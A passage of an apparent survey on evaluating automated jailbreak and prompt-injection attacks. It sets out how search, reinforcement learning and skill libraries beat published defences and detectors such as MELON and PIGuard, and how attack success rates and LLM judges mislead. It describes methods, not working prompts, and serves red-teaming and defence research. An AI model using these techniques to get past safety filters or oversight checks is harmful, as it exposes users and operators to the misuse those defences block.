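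Even with equal budgets, which method does better can depend on when the test stops. Suppose a library of known strategies solves 60% of requests within 10 queries but can never solve more than 70%, because none of its strategies works on the rest. A search with a 3% chance of success on each query solves 26% of requests after 10 queries, 70% after about 40 and 95% after 100. The library does better if the test stops at 10 queries but worse if it stops at 100, so evaluations need to measure early speed and final success separately.

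Queries also differ in how much computation they need. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, compared their own attack, AutoPI, with three others and counted the computation used in training. One attempt took 0.6 GPU-seconds for AutoPI and between 2.9 and 14.5 for the others, so an equal number of attempts would have given the others several times as much computation.

Human knowledge is the hardest thing to equalize, because it can enter through the starting prompts or through the attacker model's instructions or training data. Hu and colleagues (a different team from the one behind Red-TTT) class a method as needing human strategies if the attacker model's instructions contain some. PAIR therefore counts as needing human strategies, although other researchers often use it as an example of generic search. The test does not count a method that hides requests in an invented code, even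 though a person thought of using a code. Even RAILS, which has no attacker model, relies on some human knowledge.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had mostly tested with fixed lists of known attacks or search methods that took no account of the defence. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, used gradient methods, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human testers. For each defence, they picked the attacks they thought most likely to work, so the results show whether someone can beat a defence but don't rank the attacks.

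Three of the defences add wording to the prompt, three train the model to resist attacks, four use a separate detector, and two rely on a hidden check that the attacker supposedly does not know about. The reinforcement learning attacker received the methods section of each defence's paper. It succeeded on 98% of requests against RPO, which uses an optimized defensive prompt, and in every case against two of the training defences, Circuit Breakers and StruQ. It also succeeded in every case against Data Sentinel, which uses a hidden check.

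The evolutionary search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite candidates kept in a grid, much like the quality-diversity methods described earlier. A critic model scored each reply from 1 to 10, and the search could make up to 800 queries per scenario. It ran on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office and travel tasks while reading material that may contain planted instructions. The table shows results for two of the target models. The fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence.

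| Defence | Fixed attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search on GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
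| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The same search had a 96% success rate against Meta-SecAlign, the injection-resistant model that Claudini's algorithms also beat. The model's designers had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks.

These figures support the paper's main claim, that a low success rate for a fixed attack is weak evidence that a defence will resist an adaptive one. They also show that the target model matters as much as the defence. GPT-5 Mini with no defence resisted the search about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro did behind PIGuard, without the large loss of performance on ordinary tasks that PIGuard caused. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too. However, the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries,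 so an attacker would probably need new runs rather than longer ones.

Attacks on MELON show how much knowing a defence helps an attacker. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same actions in both runs, the instruction for those actions probably came from the planted text. The search succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 without knowledge of this check, because it happened to find injections that worked only in the first run. When the attacker model had the paper and the code, it soon looked for such injections deliberately and succeeded 95% of the time.

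The search was not fully generic in the sense used here. Its instructions to the attacker model included tips that the researchers had edited by hand, and it received the detectors' confidence scores as well as their verdicts. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among its attacks. With the search, nobody had to write tactics for each defence, but it still relied on human knowledge to find them.

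They left out one class of defence, in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text. Planted text cannot change such a plan, so the attack would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. These defences suit only some tasks, because an agent often has to read that text before it can decide what to do.

### The search against human testers

Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injections for AgentDojo agents and could watch each agent's reasoning and actions, but they did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. In 29 scenarios that both the participants and the search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while the participants as a group succeeded in all of them.

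The search ran only once on each scenario, whereas often hundreds of people tried it, and the scenario counted as a human success if any one of them succeeded. If each run of the search had an independent 69% chance of success on every scenario, two runs would succeed on 90% of scenarios and three runs on 97%, although uneven difficulty would reduce this gain. Nasr and colleagues think repeated runs would help the search considerably, because its results varied a lot between runs.

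By the same arithmetic, if 100 people each have a 3% chance of succeeding on a scenario, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them does. The 100% success rate therefore measures what an open competition can find, which is useful to a company planning one, but it does not measure how often a typical expert succeeds.

The results for individuals are closer. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. This comparison is rough as well, because people spent more effort on some scenarios than on others. The search could also use the detectors' scores, while the participants did not know there was a detector.

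The success rate per submission is even less informative. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of human submissions succeeded without a defence and 43.7% with Spotlighting. The defence is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The competition gave prizes for the shortest successful injection, so participants probably raised the rate by submitting shorter versions of injections that had already worked.

OpenAI later compared GPT-Red with the average human attack from a competition, rather than with the crowd's best result, and GPT-Red did better. The two studies are compatible because a well-trained attacker may do better than most human attempts, while a large group of people may still find something it misses.

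### Attackers with no list of strategies

In Jailbreak-Zero, Hu and colleagues give an attacker model a description of a harmful request, or of a whole category of harm, and ask it for 1,000 to 10,000 different prompts. They rely on the number of prompts instead of supplying jailbreak tactics, and the model does not revise its prompts after seeing replies. A small open model such as Llama 3 8B then answers each prompt five times. The program keeps only the prompts that draw a harmful answer all five times, and most of these also work on the intended target.

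On HarmBench requests, Jailbreak-Zero had success rates of 99.5% on GPT-4o and 96.0% on Claude 3.5. The best method whose instructions relied on human strategies reached 97.5% and 60.5%. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model hardened with circuit breakers, Jailbreak-Zero reached 83%, while the best of five earlier attacks reached 44%.

These results are good evidence that an attacker model can succeed without written tactics, at least for models of that generation. But the attacker model had presumably read about many jailbreaks during training, so nobody knows how much human knowledge it used. The method also requires a lot of screening. To test 10,000 prompts with five replies to each, the substitute model writes 50,000 answers. The real target's operator would see none of these, so counting only queries to the target makes the method look much more efficient. Hu and colleagues report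 that it compares well with iterative methods when both use the same amount of computation.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, distinguish between two ways of using an attacker model against AI agents. In template-guided search, the attacker may rewrite an injection only according to a fixed list of rules. In open-ended search, it may rewrite the text however it likes, often over hundreds of queries. They say that open-ended search often has the higher attack success rate. They make this claim to explain why they tested with two open-ended methods, TAP and a genetic search, and it does not come from a controlled comparison with template-guided search. The claim is also about success by the end of the search, when a method that started slowly may have caught up over hundreds of queries per task.

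### Starting from known strategies

*JailbreakSkill* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison at a fixed number of queries. It turns each of 16 jailbreak techniques from papers, software and websites into a "skill", a reusable procedure for rewriting a request. The skills encode or alter the text, present the request as code or a structured document, or place it in another setting.

In the first phase, the program tries up to ten skills on each request and stops at the first success. It chooses among them with a standard rule from the study of slot-machine problems, where a player must find the best machine while still trying the others. The score of skill $j$ on harm category $r$ is

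$$\bar z_{j,r} + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_r}{n_{j,r}}}$$

Here $\bar z_{j,r}$ is the skill's average rating from the judge in that category, $n_{j,r}$ is how often the program has used the skill there, and $N_r$ is the total number of uses across all skills. The second term favours skills with few trials, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Choosing skills this way instead of at random raised the average success rate from 63.9% to 72.0% on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, and from 60.7% to 68.1% on HarmBench.

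On two weaker targets, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the library needed fewer than two calls per request on average, while TAP needed between three and a little over five. Averaged over eight models, the library's success rate after ten calls was about the same as TAP's on AdvBench (72.0% vs. 70.9%) and higher on HarmBench (68.1% vs. 54.6%).

In the second phase, an agent looks for patterns in the failures and writes new skills by revising, combining or adding to the old ones. It tries up to 20 new skills on each unsolved request. The table compares both phases with TAP and PAIR on three commercial models.

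| Target and requests | Skills, 10 calls | TAP, 10 calls | PAIR, 10 calls | Skills, 30 calls | TAP, 30 calls | PAIR, 30 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, AdvBench | 13.9% | 19.6% | 29.4% | 62.5% | 28.5% | 45.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, AdvBench | 64.4% | 73.5% | 27.7% | 75.8% | 88.1% | 41.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, AdvBench | 41.9% | 66.5% | 40.6% | 51.4% | 78.1% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.4, HarmBench | 26.8% | 10.8% | 22.0% | 41.0% | 16.8% | 32.3% |
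| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HarmBench | 56.8% | 51.0% | 37.3% | 71.3% | 64.8% | 48.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, HarmBench | 38.5% | 31.5% | 25.8% | 48.0% | 42.5% | 35.0% |

On AdvBench, at least one search did better than the 16 original skills on each of these models after ten calls, but on HarmBench the skills did best on all three. A tester who used only one of the two sets would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about strong targets.

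The largest change came on GPT-5.4, where the original skills, supplied by people, did badly and the agent's new ones raised the success rate on AdvBench from 13.9% to 62.5%. PAIR also gained about 16 points from the 20 extra calls, so the additional tries explain some of the increase. The rest is probably due to the agent's work on failed attacks.

The 62.5% includes successes on the requests that the agent used to develop and select its skills. Wen and colleagues therefore tested seven of the best new skills on requests that had not been used to develop them. With one prompt per request, the skills succeeded 36.2% of the time on average against the models they were developed against, and 25.6% to 40.6% of the time against two other models.

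The comparison has two further limits. The budget counts calls to the target but not to the models that write and analyse the attacks. JailbreakSkill's skill library also carries experience from one request to the next, whereas a search such as TAP starts again each time. This memory is a real advantage, but a search without hand-written strategies could also carry experience over.

### Choosing among jailbreaks that already exist

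An attacker could also use published jailbreaks instead of inventing new ones. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) asked how well someone without expertise could do by choosing among 70 of them. Testing all 70 on the 9,036 requests in their training set would take about 632,000 queries to each target. A program that learns as it goes needs only about 9,000, because it can try one jailbreak per request.

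The success of such a program depends on its regret, the difference between the ASR of the single best jailbreak and the ASR of the program's own choices:

$$\text{regret} = \text{ASR}_{\text{best}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{program}}$$

For suitable learning rules, theory guarantees that the average regret shrinks towards zero as the number of training requests grows.

Shukla and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models. The models answered an average of 44% of the harmful requests with no jailbreak, and up to 73% with one of the leading jailbreaks. Thompson sampling did better because it could learn which jailbreak worked best on each model. When it was trained on some subjects and tested on others, its average success rate was 84.6%. With five jailbreaks per request, the best programs reached about 97%.

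The difference was greatest on gpt-oss-20b, where Thompson sampling succeeded on 49% of requests, compared with 6% for a jailbreak that was among the best on other models. A quick trial of all 70 jailbreaks on a small sample is less reliable than Thompson sampling. On a Llama model, the researchers found an order of requests that led the quick trial to pick a jailbreak with a 5.1% success rate, while Thompson sampling reached 67.2% with the same order. They had looked for an order that would mislead the quick trial, so the 5.1% is close to a worst case.

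Most of these targets were weak, as the 44% shows. A program that only selects from a library cannot succeed where every entry fails. In a small test on xAI's Grok, preferences learned on a Llama model gave a success rate of 21%. Shukla and colleagues note that commercial services have filters whose details are not public, so the low figure may reflect the filters, the model or poor transfer.

### Targets that refuse everything at first

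Known strategies seem most necessary when a target refuses every early attempt, because a search then has no successes to build on. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, found a way to give the search easier targets first. They trained a copy of the target to stop refusing, which changed its weights from $W_0$ to $W_0+\Delta W$. They then made intermediate versions with the weights

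$$W = W_0 + \alpha\,\Delta W$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the target refuses almost nothing, and at $\alpha = 0$ it is the original model. The attacker starts training by reinforcement learning against the easiest version and moves to a harder one when its average reward is high enough. It receives a description of the behaviour to elicit and a judge's scores, but no jailbreak strategies.

The researchers chose kinds of dangerous assistance that an untrained attacker had never obtained from the original model in thousands of attempts. They trained a separate attacker for each kind, with three repetitions, and compared the curriculum with two alternatives. One was training directly against the original model. The other rewarded the attacker for results on a weakened model, adjusted for how likely the original model was to give the same answers.

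The curriculum had the highest average success rate in all twelve combinations of target and behaviour. On gpt-oss-120b, between 26% and 61% of its prompts worked. On Gemma 4 31B, its success rate ranged from below 1% to 50%, and some repetitions found nothing. Direct training never succeeded on Gemma, with or without the model's reasoning mode.

The methods ranked differently when one attacker trained on eight behaviours together. On 39 behaviours it had not trained on, the adjusted-reward method succeeded 60.0% of the time against Gemma, the curriculum 44.2% and direct training 7.0%. Against gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 62.8%, 54.3% and 56.4%. Direct training did well against gpt-oss-120b probably because the eight behaviours included some easy ones, which gave the attacker its first successes. Burzyński and colleagues were surprised by how badly the adjusted-reward method did on single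 behaviours, and attempts to fix it helped in only one of six runs.

An automated attacker does not necessarily need human strategies when a strong target refuses everything. It can first practise on a less cautious copy of the target, but making that copy requires the target's weights. A developer can do this for internal testing, but an outsider testing a commercial model would have to practise on a substitute or start from a weakness that people had found.

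### Finding different attacks

A search that succeeds often may still overlook whole kinds of attack. Damianakis and Psounis explain why this matters for a defender. Let $R_c$ be the share of scenarios in which a target resists the best attacker who uses only techniques of class $c$. If a test covers the classes in $S$, a subset of all the classes $C$, then

$$\min_{c\in S} R_c \;\ge\; \min_{c\in C} R_c$$

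A test that omits the class of attack the target resists least makes the target look safer than it is. In a result from Google, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios over 150 attempts. When the attacker used only one known technique, which imitates the structure of a conversation, the model resisted in 36%. The unrestricted attacker could have used the same technique, so a general search with a limited budget evidently failed to exploit a weakness that people could already describe.

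AutoPI varies its attacks by working from a published taxonomy of prompt injections, which has six classes, 34 techniques and 132 more specific forms. An attacker model writes an injection of each form for the given scenario, and the program tries them in turn until one succeeds. It can then rework the failures using a judge. Coverage is the share of classes or techniques that produced at least one success anywhere in the test.

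On AgentDojo with Qwen3.6-35B as the target, AutoPI succeeded with over 90% of the techniques and in more than 70% of the scenarios. None of the three rival attackers succeeded with more than 65% of the techniques. When each attacker had the same total computation, however, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning had the highest attack success rate, and a version of AutoPI that only rewrote the benchmark's hand-written injection came second. Damianakis and Psounis found that a strong starting injection brings success in fewer attempts but with fewer techniques, and that a weak one does worse on both counts. This is direct evidence that a human-written starting point can substantially affect a seemingly automated result.

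The coverage figures favour AutoPI to some extent, because it searches with the same taxonomy that defines the measure. The researchers labelled all attacks from their text alone and added a diversity measure that does not use the taxonomy. AutoPI's breadth still depends on that human-made taxonomy, so both the search and the coverage score would miss any kind of attack it leaves out.

Hu and colleagues' *Jailbreak-Zero* defines coverage differently, as the share of harm categories and languages in which an attacker finds enough distinct successful prompts. An attacker could cover every category with a single technique, so high coverage of harms does not imply high coverage of techniques.

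Attacks that often succeed can still make poor training data if they lack variety, as He and colleagues show. They generated training examples for Qwen3-4B with two attackers trained by reinforcement learning, PISmith and RL-Hammer. During training, PISmith succeeded in 68.75% of its attempts and RL-Hammer in 33.39%. But the model trained on PISmith's attacks was more vulnerable afterwards. The strongest of three unfamiliar attacks succeeded against it 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the model trained on RL-Hammer's attacks. Both attackers mostly repeated a few strategies, and rewards for different wording did not prevent this.

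PIPETTE instead rewards successful attacks that the components of earlier attacks cannot explain. Adaptive attacks against models trained with it succeeded in 0% to 10% of AgentDojo cases. A defender may therefore want a different attacker from the one with the highest success rate, and may value a list of strategies for its variety even if a search can succeed without one.

### Single models and whole pipelines

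Nearly all of these comparisons concern single models. Jailbreak-Zero, JailbreakSkill, the bandit study and the curriculum study attacked models without adding separate safety layers, although the commercial models may already have had some. The main AutoPI experiments and the PIPETTE experiments attacked single agents.

Nasr and colleagues come closest to comparing people and search on a pipeline, because some of the 29 scenarios that both attempted had a detector in front of the agent. The difference of 69% to 100% therefore includes results from some two-layer systems. But the search had access to the detector's scores, which an outsider would seldom get, and these systems had no classifier for the agent's output. The researchers say their attacks also worked against several detectors combined, but they report success rates only for one external defence at a time.

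Attacks on pipelines with stronger classifiers suggest that human strategies and generic search suit different layers. STACK, which added strings found by search to PAP's rewrites, and Boundary Point Jailbreaking both used human strategies against the target model and generic search against the classifiers around it. To test whether search can replace human strategies altogether, researchers would have to remove those strategies from one of these attacks, use search against the target model as well, and compare this version with the original on the same pipeline with the same number of queries.

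## How success is measured and where the numbers mislead

Even when two attacks face the same pipeline with the same number of queries, their success rates depend on how the testers count successes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the "attack success rate" is usually the share of goals an attacker achieves. The name misleadingly suggests the share of attacks that work. If an attack makes 50 attempts at a request and one works, the request counts as a success and the 49 failures are left out of the rate.

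If an attack success rate (ASR) is treated as an estimate of an underlying probability, two ASRs are comparable only when they accurately estimate the same kind of probability. Similarly, a medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would be worthless, however many patients took part.

### What the judge accepts

Judges usually work from a rubric, a written description of what counts as success. Gautam and colleagues compared two rubrics for AutoRISE, using three models from different companies as judges and counting a response as harmful if at least two judged it so. They checked the verdicts against human labels on 1,100 prompt-response pairs from three public datasets.

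They began with the rubric from StrongREJECT, a set of requests with its own scoring method. They found that it failed to distinguish engaging with a harmful topic from giving harmful help. An essay on how police investigate poisonings, for example, engages with the topic but may be no use to a poisoner. They replaced the rubric with one that scores whether the response gives usable instructions for wrongdoing or otherwise makes harm easier.

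| Average over the three datasets | Rubric that rewards engagement | Rubric that asks for harmful help |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of flagged responses that people also called harmful) | 66.5% | 91.3% |
| Recall (share of harmful responses that the judges flagged) | 90.6% | 86.0% |
| F1 (harmonic mean of precision and recall) | 74.5% | 88.2% |

On the JailbreakBench dataset, fewer than half of the successes under the old rubric were real. On JailJudge, the two rubrics differed by only four points of F1. The new rubric also misses more harmful responses than the old one. That trade-off is sensible for guiding a search, because false successes would misdirect it, but a defender certifying a pipeline may worry more about the misses. Neither rubric tests whether the instructions in a response would work, which depends partly on whether a jailbroken model keeps its abilities.

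Precision also depends on how often attacks succeed. The figures for the two larger datasets imply that about half the responses were harmful and that the judges wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the others. If only 1% of the responses from a strong pipeline were harmful and the judges made errors at the same rates, they would correctly flag about 82 out of 10,000 responses and wrongly flag about 356. Precision would fall from 96% to 19%. The real drop would probably be smaller, because a strong pipeline returns mostly standard refusals, which are easy to judge. Still, a judge that did well on a balanced dataset may be much less reliable when attacks rarely succeed.

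Judge errors can also make equally safe systems look different. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. The expected ASR is then

$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge classifies about 80% of the responses from each correctly. But the measured attack success rate (ASR) is 60% for one system and 46% for the other. This happens if the judge counts 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed ones as successes on the first system, but 76% and 16% on the second. A tester who knows these two rates, $t$ for successful attacks and $f$ for failed ones, can recover the true success rate as $(\text{ASR}-f)/(t-f)$, which gives 50% for both systems. The judge's overall accuracy is not enough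 for this correction, and error rates from one target or attack may not apply to another.

### How much judges disagree

In their seven-layer study, Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the judge's consistency by sending it the same prompt twice, at the setting that should make its answers least random. Across 6,474 such pairs, the score changed in 17.6% and the verdict on whether the attack had succeeded changed in 4.7%. They therefore had the judge rate each distinct response five times and took the majority verdict. They also gave identical responses the same verdict, because otherwise two layers that returned the same text could appear to differ.

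The judge refused to rate 240 of 8,003 responses. Of these, 197 came from the genetic search, and 152 of the 197 were successful attacks. The judge was a model with safety training, so it probably refused because the text was harmful. A second judge from another company rated all 240 and counted 167 as successes. Treating the missing verdicts as failed attacks would have made the attack success rate 7 to 9 points too low for every layer except the guard model.

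The two judges also rated samples of the same responses, and agreed on 78% to 87% of them. Some agreement arises by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was between 0.33 and 0.59, a range usually described as fair to moderate. On Llama-2 the judges agreed on 90% to 93% of responses, but kappa was only 0.43 to 0.52. Nearly all of those responses were refusals, so two judges with little skill would also have agreed most of the time.

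One researcher then labelled 618 responses without knowing the automated verdicts. Where the judge's five ratings had split, the human label matched the majority verdict 56% of the time, which was no better than chance. Overall, the researcher counted 494 successes and the automated judges counted 402. Replacing the automated verdicts with the human labels where they existed raised the attack success rate by at most six points for any layer and did not change the conclusion about shared weaknesses. The sample had only one annotator and consisted mostly of hard cases, so these figures do not measure the judges' accuracy on ordinary responses.

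### How a search comes to exploit its judge

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that an automated judge often mistook harmless responses for harmful ones. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models, used the judge to pick out responses that seemed harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. People rated only 1,437 (22%) as harmful, even though a response could count as harmful if it gave only partial help or instructions that didn't work. Four other judges were right only slightly more than half the time on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses.

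Judges in general may still do better than a coin flip. The human labellers received only responses that the first judge had flagged as successes, so the sample left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. It also left out any successes the first judge missed, so the labels can reveal only its false successes. Alotaibi and Ahmed's annotator found more missed successes than false ones, but checked responses with both verdicts, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

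False successes are a bigger problem in longer searches, because the search keeps whatever the judge rates highly. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags one response in 1,000. If the errors are independent, an attack that makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one false success. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N made up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest attack success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision.

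An attack that uses the judge's score to improve its prompts can exploit the judge more directly. A prompt change that fools the judge raises the score just as one that draws out real harm does, and the program cannot tell the two apart. The human ratings in the same study showed no consistent rise in harmfulness as the attacks progressed. Red-TTT's average lead also shrank by more than half when a separate model rescored its results. STACK poses a related problem because it makes the target repeat a string that fools the output classifier and might also fool the judge. McKenzie and colleagues therefore removed the string from each answer before judging.

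Adding more judges does not necessarily solve the problem, because judges tend to make the same mistakes, as similar safety layers do. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, three judges were right 51% to 59% of the time overall, but on only 17% to 30% of the responses that all the other judges got wrong. AutoRISE used one set of three judges both to guide its search and to count the final successes, and all three were also among the 11 models that received its final prompts. Its human-labelled pairs came from public datasets, so they do not show how accurate the judges were on responses that the search selected using their verdicts.

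Testers get a stronger check if they guide the search with one judge, count successes with another, and have people read a sample of the results. They can also continue after the first apparent success. If each flagged response has a 22% chance of being truly harmful, ten flagged responses have a 92% chance of including at least one that is. The 92% figure again assumes independent errors, but an error in interpreting a request may affect the judge's verdict on every answer to it.

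### How the number of attempts changes the result

The formula for Best-of-N applies to any attack that makes $N$ independent attempts, each with success probability $p$. The chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If each try succeeds independently with probability $p = 0.01$, the chance of at least one success in $N = 100$ tries is $1 - (1 - p)^N$, or about 63%. An attack that almost never works on a single try can therefore have a high attack success rate (ASR) without any improvement to its prompts, if one success in $N$ tries is enough to count.

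The average value of $p$ is not enough to predict the ASR, because requests differ. If request $i$ has a success probability of $p_i$ and there are $n$ requests, the expected ASR after $N$ attempts per request is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^N\right]$$

The table compares two sets of requests for which a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time on average.

| Attempts per request | Every request has $p = 0.01$ | Half have $p = 0.02$ and half have $p = 0$ |
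|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 50% |

A test with one attempt per request would not distinguish these sets, nor would a test with ten attempts per request unless it were very large. Extrapolating from a few attempts per request to many is therefore unreliable.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect on Llama 2. Making the model's answers more random left the success rate for a single answer at about 20%, except at the most extreme settings. But more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none, so the ASR over 49 attempts rose.

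In a 2023 comparison, the attack Generation Exploitation had an attack success rate of 89% and GCG had 31%. Generation Exploitation picked the best of 392 answers per request, while GCG got one answer. Even if each answer had only a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 answers would be 98%, so the comparison does not show which attack is better.

Repeating a harmful request can be an effective attack. Researchers took 160 requests from an earlier evaluation of 17 jailbreaks and sent each one, unchanged, to a Llama 2 model 50 times. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. The best jailbreak in the earlier evaluation had reached 88% with a similar number of attempts, and many of the others were below 60%. The two evaluations did not use identical judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but a new attack that makes $N$ attempts should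 at least do better than sending the plain request $N$ times.

An unequal search can even make a defence look harmful. In the seven-layer study, the genetic search succeeded on 50% of requests when Llama-2 had the perturb-and-vote wrapper and on only 15% when it had no added layer. However, each search against a layer started from the final prompts of the search against the bare model, so its prompts had been refined for longer. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave both systems the prompts found against the wrapper in one of the runs, the attack success rate was 42% for the bare model and 53% with the wrapper. Better prompts therefore accounted for most of the original gap, and chance could explain the difference that remained.

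Wang and colleagues argue that repeated trial and error can eventually get unsafe output even from a well-trained model, so a success after a very large search may reflect the effort rather than a structural weakness. This is a good reason to report the attack success rate at several search budgets. The large budgets still matter because a real attacker can succeed by persistence if the operator does nothing to stop it.

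### What each kind of budget leaves out

Testers measure budgets in several units, and two attacks with equal budgets in one unit may have very different budgets in another.

| Unit | What it is useful for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the target | Estimating how much of the attack the operator could detect | Work on substitutes, calls to attacker models and judges, and the length of each prompt |
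| Tokens | Comparing short prompts with long conversations | The size of the models, and any training that the count does not cover |
| GPU-hours | Comparing computation, including training | The type of processor, models reached through online services, and people's work |
| Money | Judging whether an attacker could afford the attack | Changes in price, unpaid labour, and accounts lost to bans unless the testers add them |

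A count of queries to the target leaves out judging, which accounted for 54% to 72% of AutoRISE's spending. Whatever the unit, a reported figure can also leave out development work, as the figures for UniAttack and STACK do.

A comparison between attacks with unequal budgets is still informative when the attack with the smaller budget does better. In the seven-layer study, the genetic search evaluated about 1.73 million candidates and the attacker model about 57,600. Where the genetic search did better, the larger number of candidates may be the reason. The attacker model did better against the guard model with far fewer candidates, so the number of candidates cannot explain that result.

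### The harmless requests a pipeline refuses

A pipeline that refuses everything has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, so an ASR needs to be reported with an over-refusal rate measured at the same thresholds. McKenzie and colleagues controlled for this by setting all their pipelines to the same refusal rate. Otherwise, a lower ASR might have reflected only a stricter threshold rather than a better classifier.

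The choice of harmless requests also matters. The table compares two sets from the seven-layer study, the 100 harmless counterparts and the 400 OR-Bench benchmark prompts that models tend to refuse wrongly. It shows the share of each set that received no answer from Vicuna alone and with one added layer.

| Setup | Harmless counterparts | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna alone | 8% | 16% |
| With the perturb-and-vote wrapper | 20% | 31% |
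| With the guard model | 26% | 35% |
| With the middle-layer probe | 26% | 25% |
| With the refusal prompt | 39% | 86% |

The guard model and the probe did equally well on the counterparts, but the probe did better on OR-Bench. A tester who used only the counterparts would have missed that difference.

Alotaibi and Ahmed count every harmless request that gets no answer, because the user is affected the same way whichever component refused. Counting only classifier blocks would give the refusal prompt an over-refusal rate of zero, since it contains no classifier, even though it caused more refusals than any other layer. Where thresholds are adjustable, testers can measure the attack success rate at several over-refusal rates, and an operator can use the result for the rate its customers would accept.

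### Which forbidden requests

A *dual-use* request has both harmful and legitimate purposes. A question about how a certain fraud works could come from a criminal or from a bank's security team. A classifier that lets the question through has not necessarily made a mistake, and the answer may give an attacker little help. Counting such answers as successful attacks can overstate the danger.

StrongREJECT has 313 requests on subjects such as illegal goods, violence, hate and disinformation, and McKenzie and colleagues think many of them are dual-use. ClearHarm contains only requests that a model cannot fulfil without giving information that could cause severe harm, so it is better for testing protection against catastrophic misuse, but it covers a narrower range of harm.

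The choice of dataset can change a result in either direction. Against the Gemma 2 pipeline, PAP had some success on StrongREJECT and none on ClearHarm, but most of the pipelines built from published guard models were especially vulnerable on ClearHarm. A tester therefore cannot use a result on one dataset to estimate the result on the other.

Some datasets include harmless requests. The 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues reused were supposed to violate AI companies' policies, but one asks for tips on using adult dating apps. The researchers judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests about political activities. They considered seven borderline and two acceptable. In the original evaluation, models answered 31% to 52% of the 160 requests without any jailbreak, and 80% to 94% in some categories. These high rates are weak evidence about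 safety if the models were right to answer, and some of the successes from simple repetition were probably harmless too.

The number of requests limits precision. For an ASR of $p$ measured on $n$ independent requests, the standard error is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 requests and an attack success rate (ASR) of 50%, the standard error is five percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus ten points. If no attack succeeds in $n$ independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on the ASR is roughly $3/n$. Alotaibi and Ahmed had no successes in 300 attempts on the seven-layer Llama-2 pipeline, which would put the limit at 1%, but the true limit is higher because they used the same 100 requests three times. They report that they found no success within the budget, not that the rate is zero, since a different or longer attack might have succeeded.

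### What a report on a pipeline must state

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define what they are measuring, compare only like quantities, check that the requests are really forbidden, and report the judge's errors for each target and attack. For a layered pipeline, readers need at least the following information:

- the version of the target model, every layer, the order of the layers, and their thresholds
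- what the attacker knew about the layers, which verdicts or scores it received, and whether the operator had switched off account bans
- the source and number of the forbidden requests, and the policy that forbids them
- the rubric, the judge's error rates on a human-labelled sample from the same test, the treatment of missing verdicts, and whether the search used the same judge
- the number of attempts per request, how many had to succeed, and the ASR at several budgets
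- the queries, computation and money spent, including development and work on substitutes
- the over-refusal rate of the whole pipeline on ordinary traffic and on harmless requests about sensitive subjects
- the number of independent runs and the variation between them, including runs that failed

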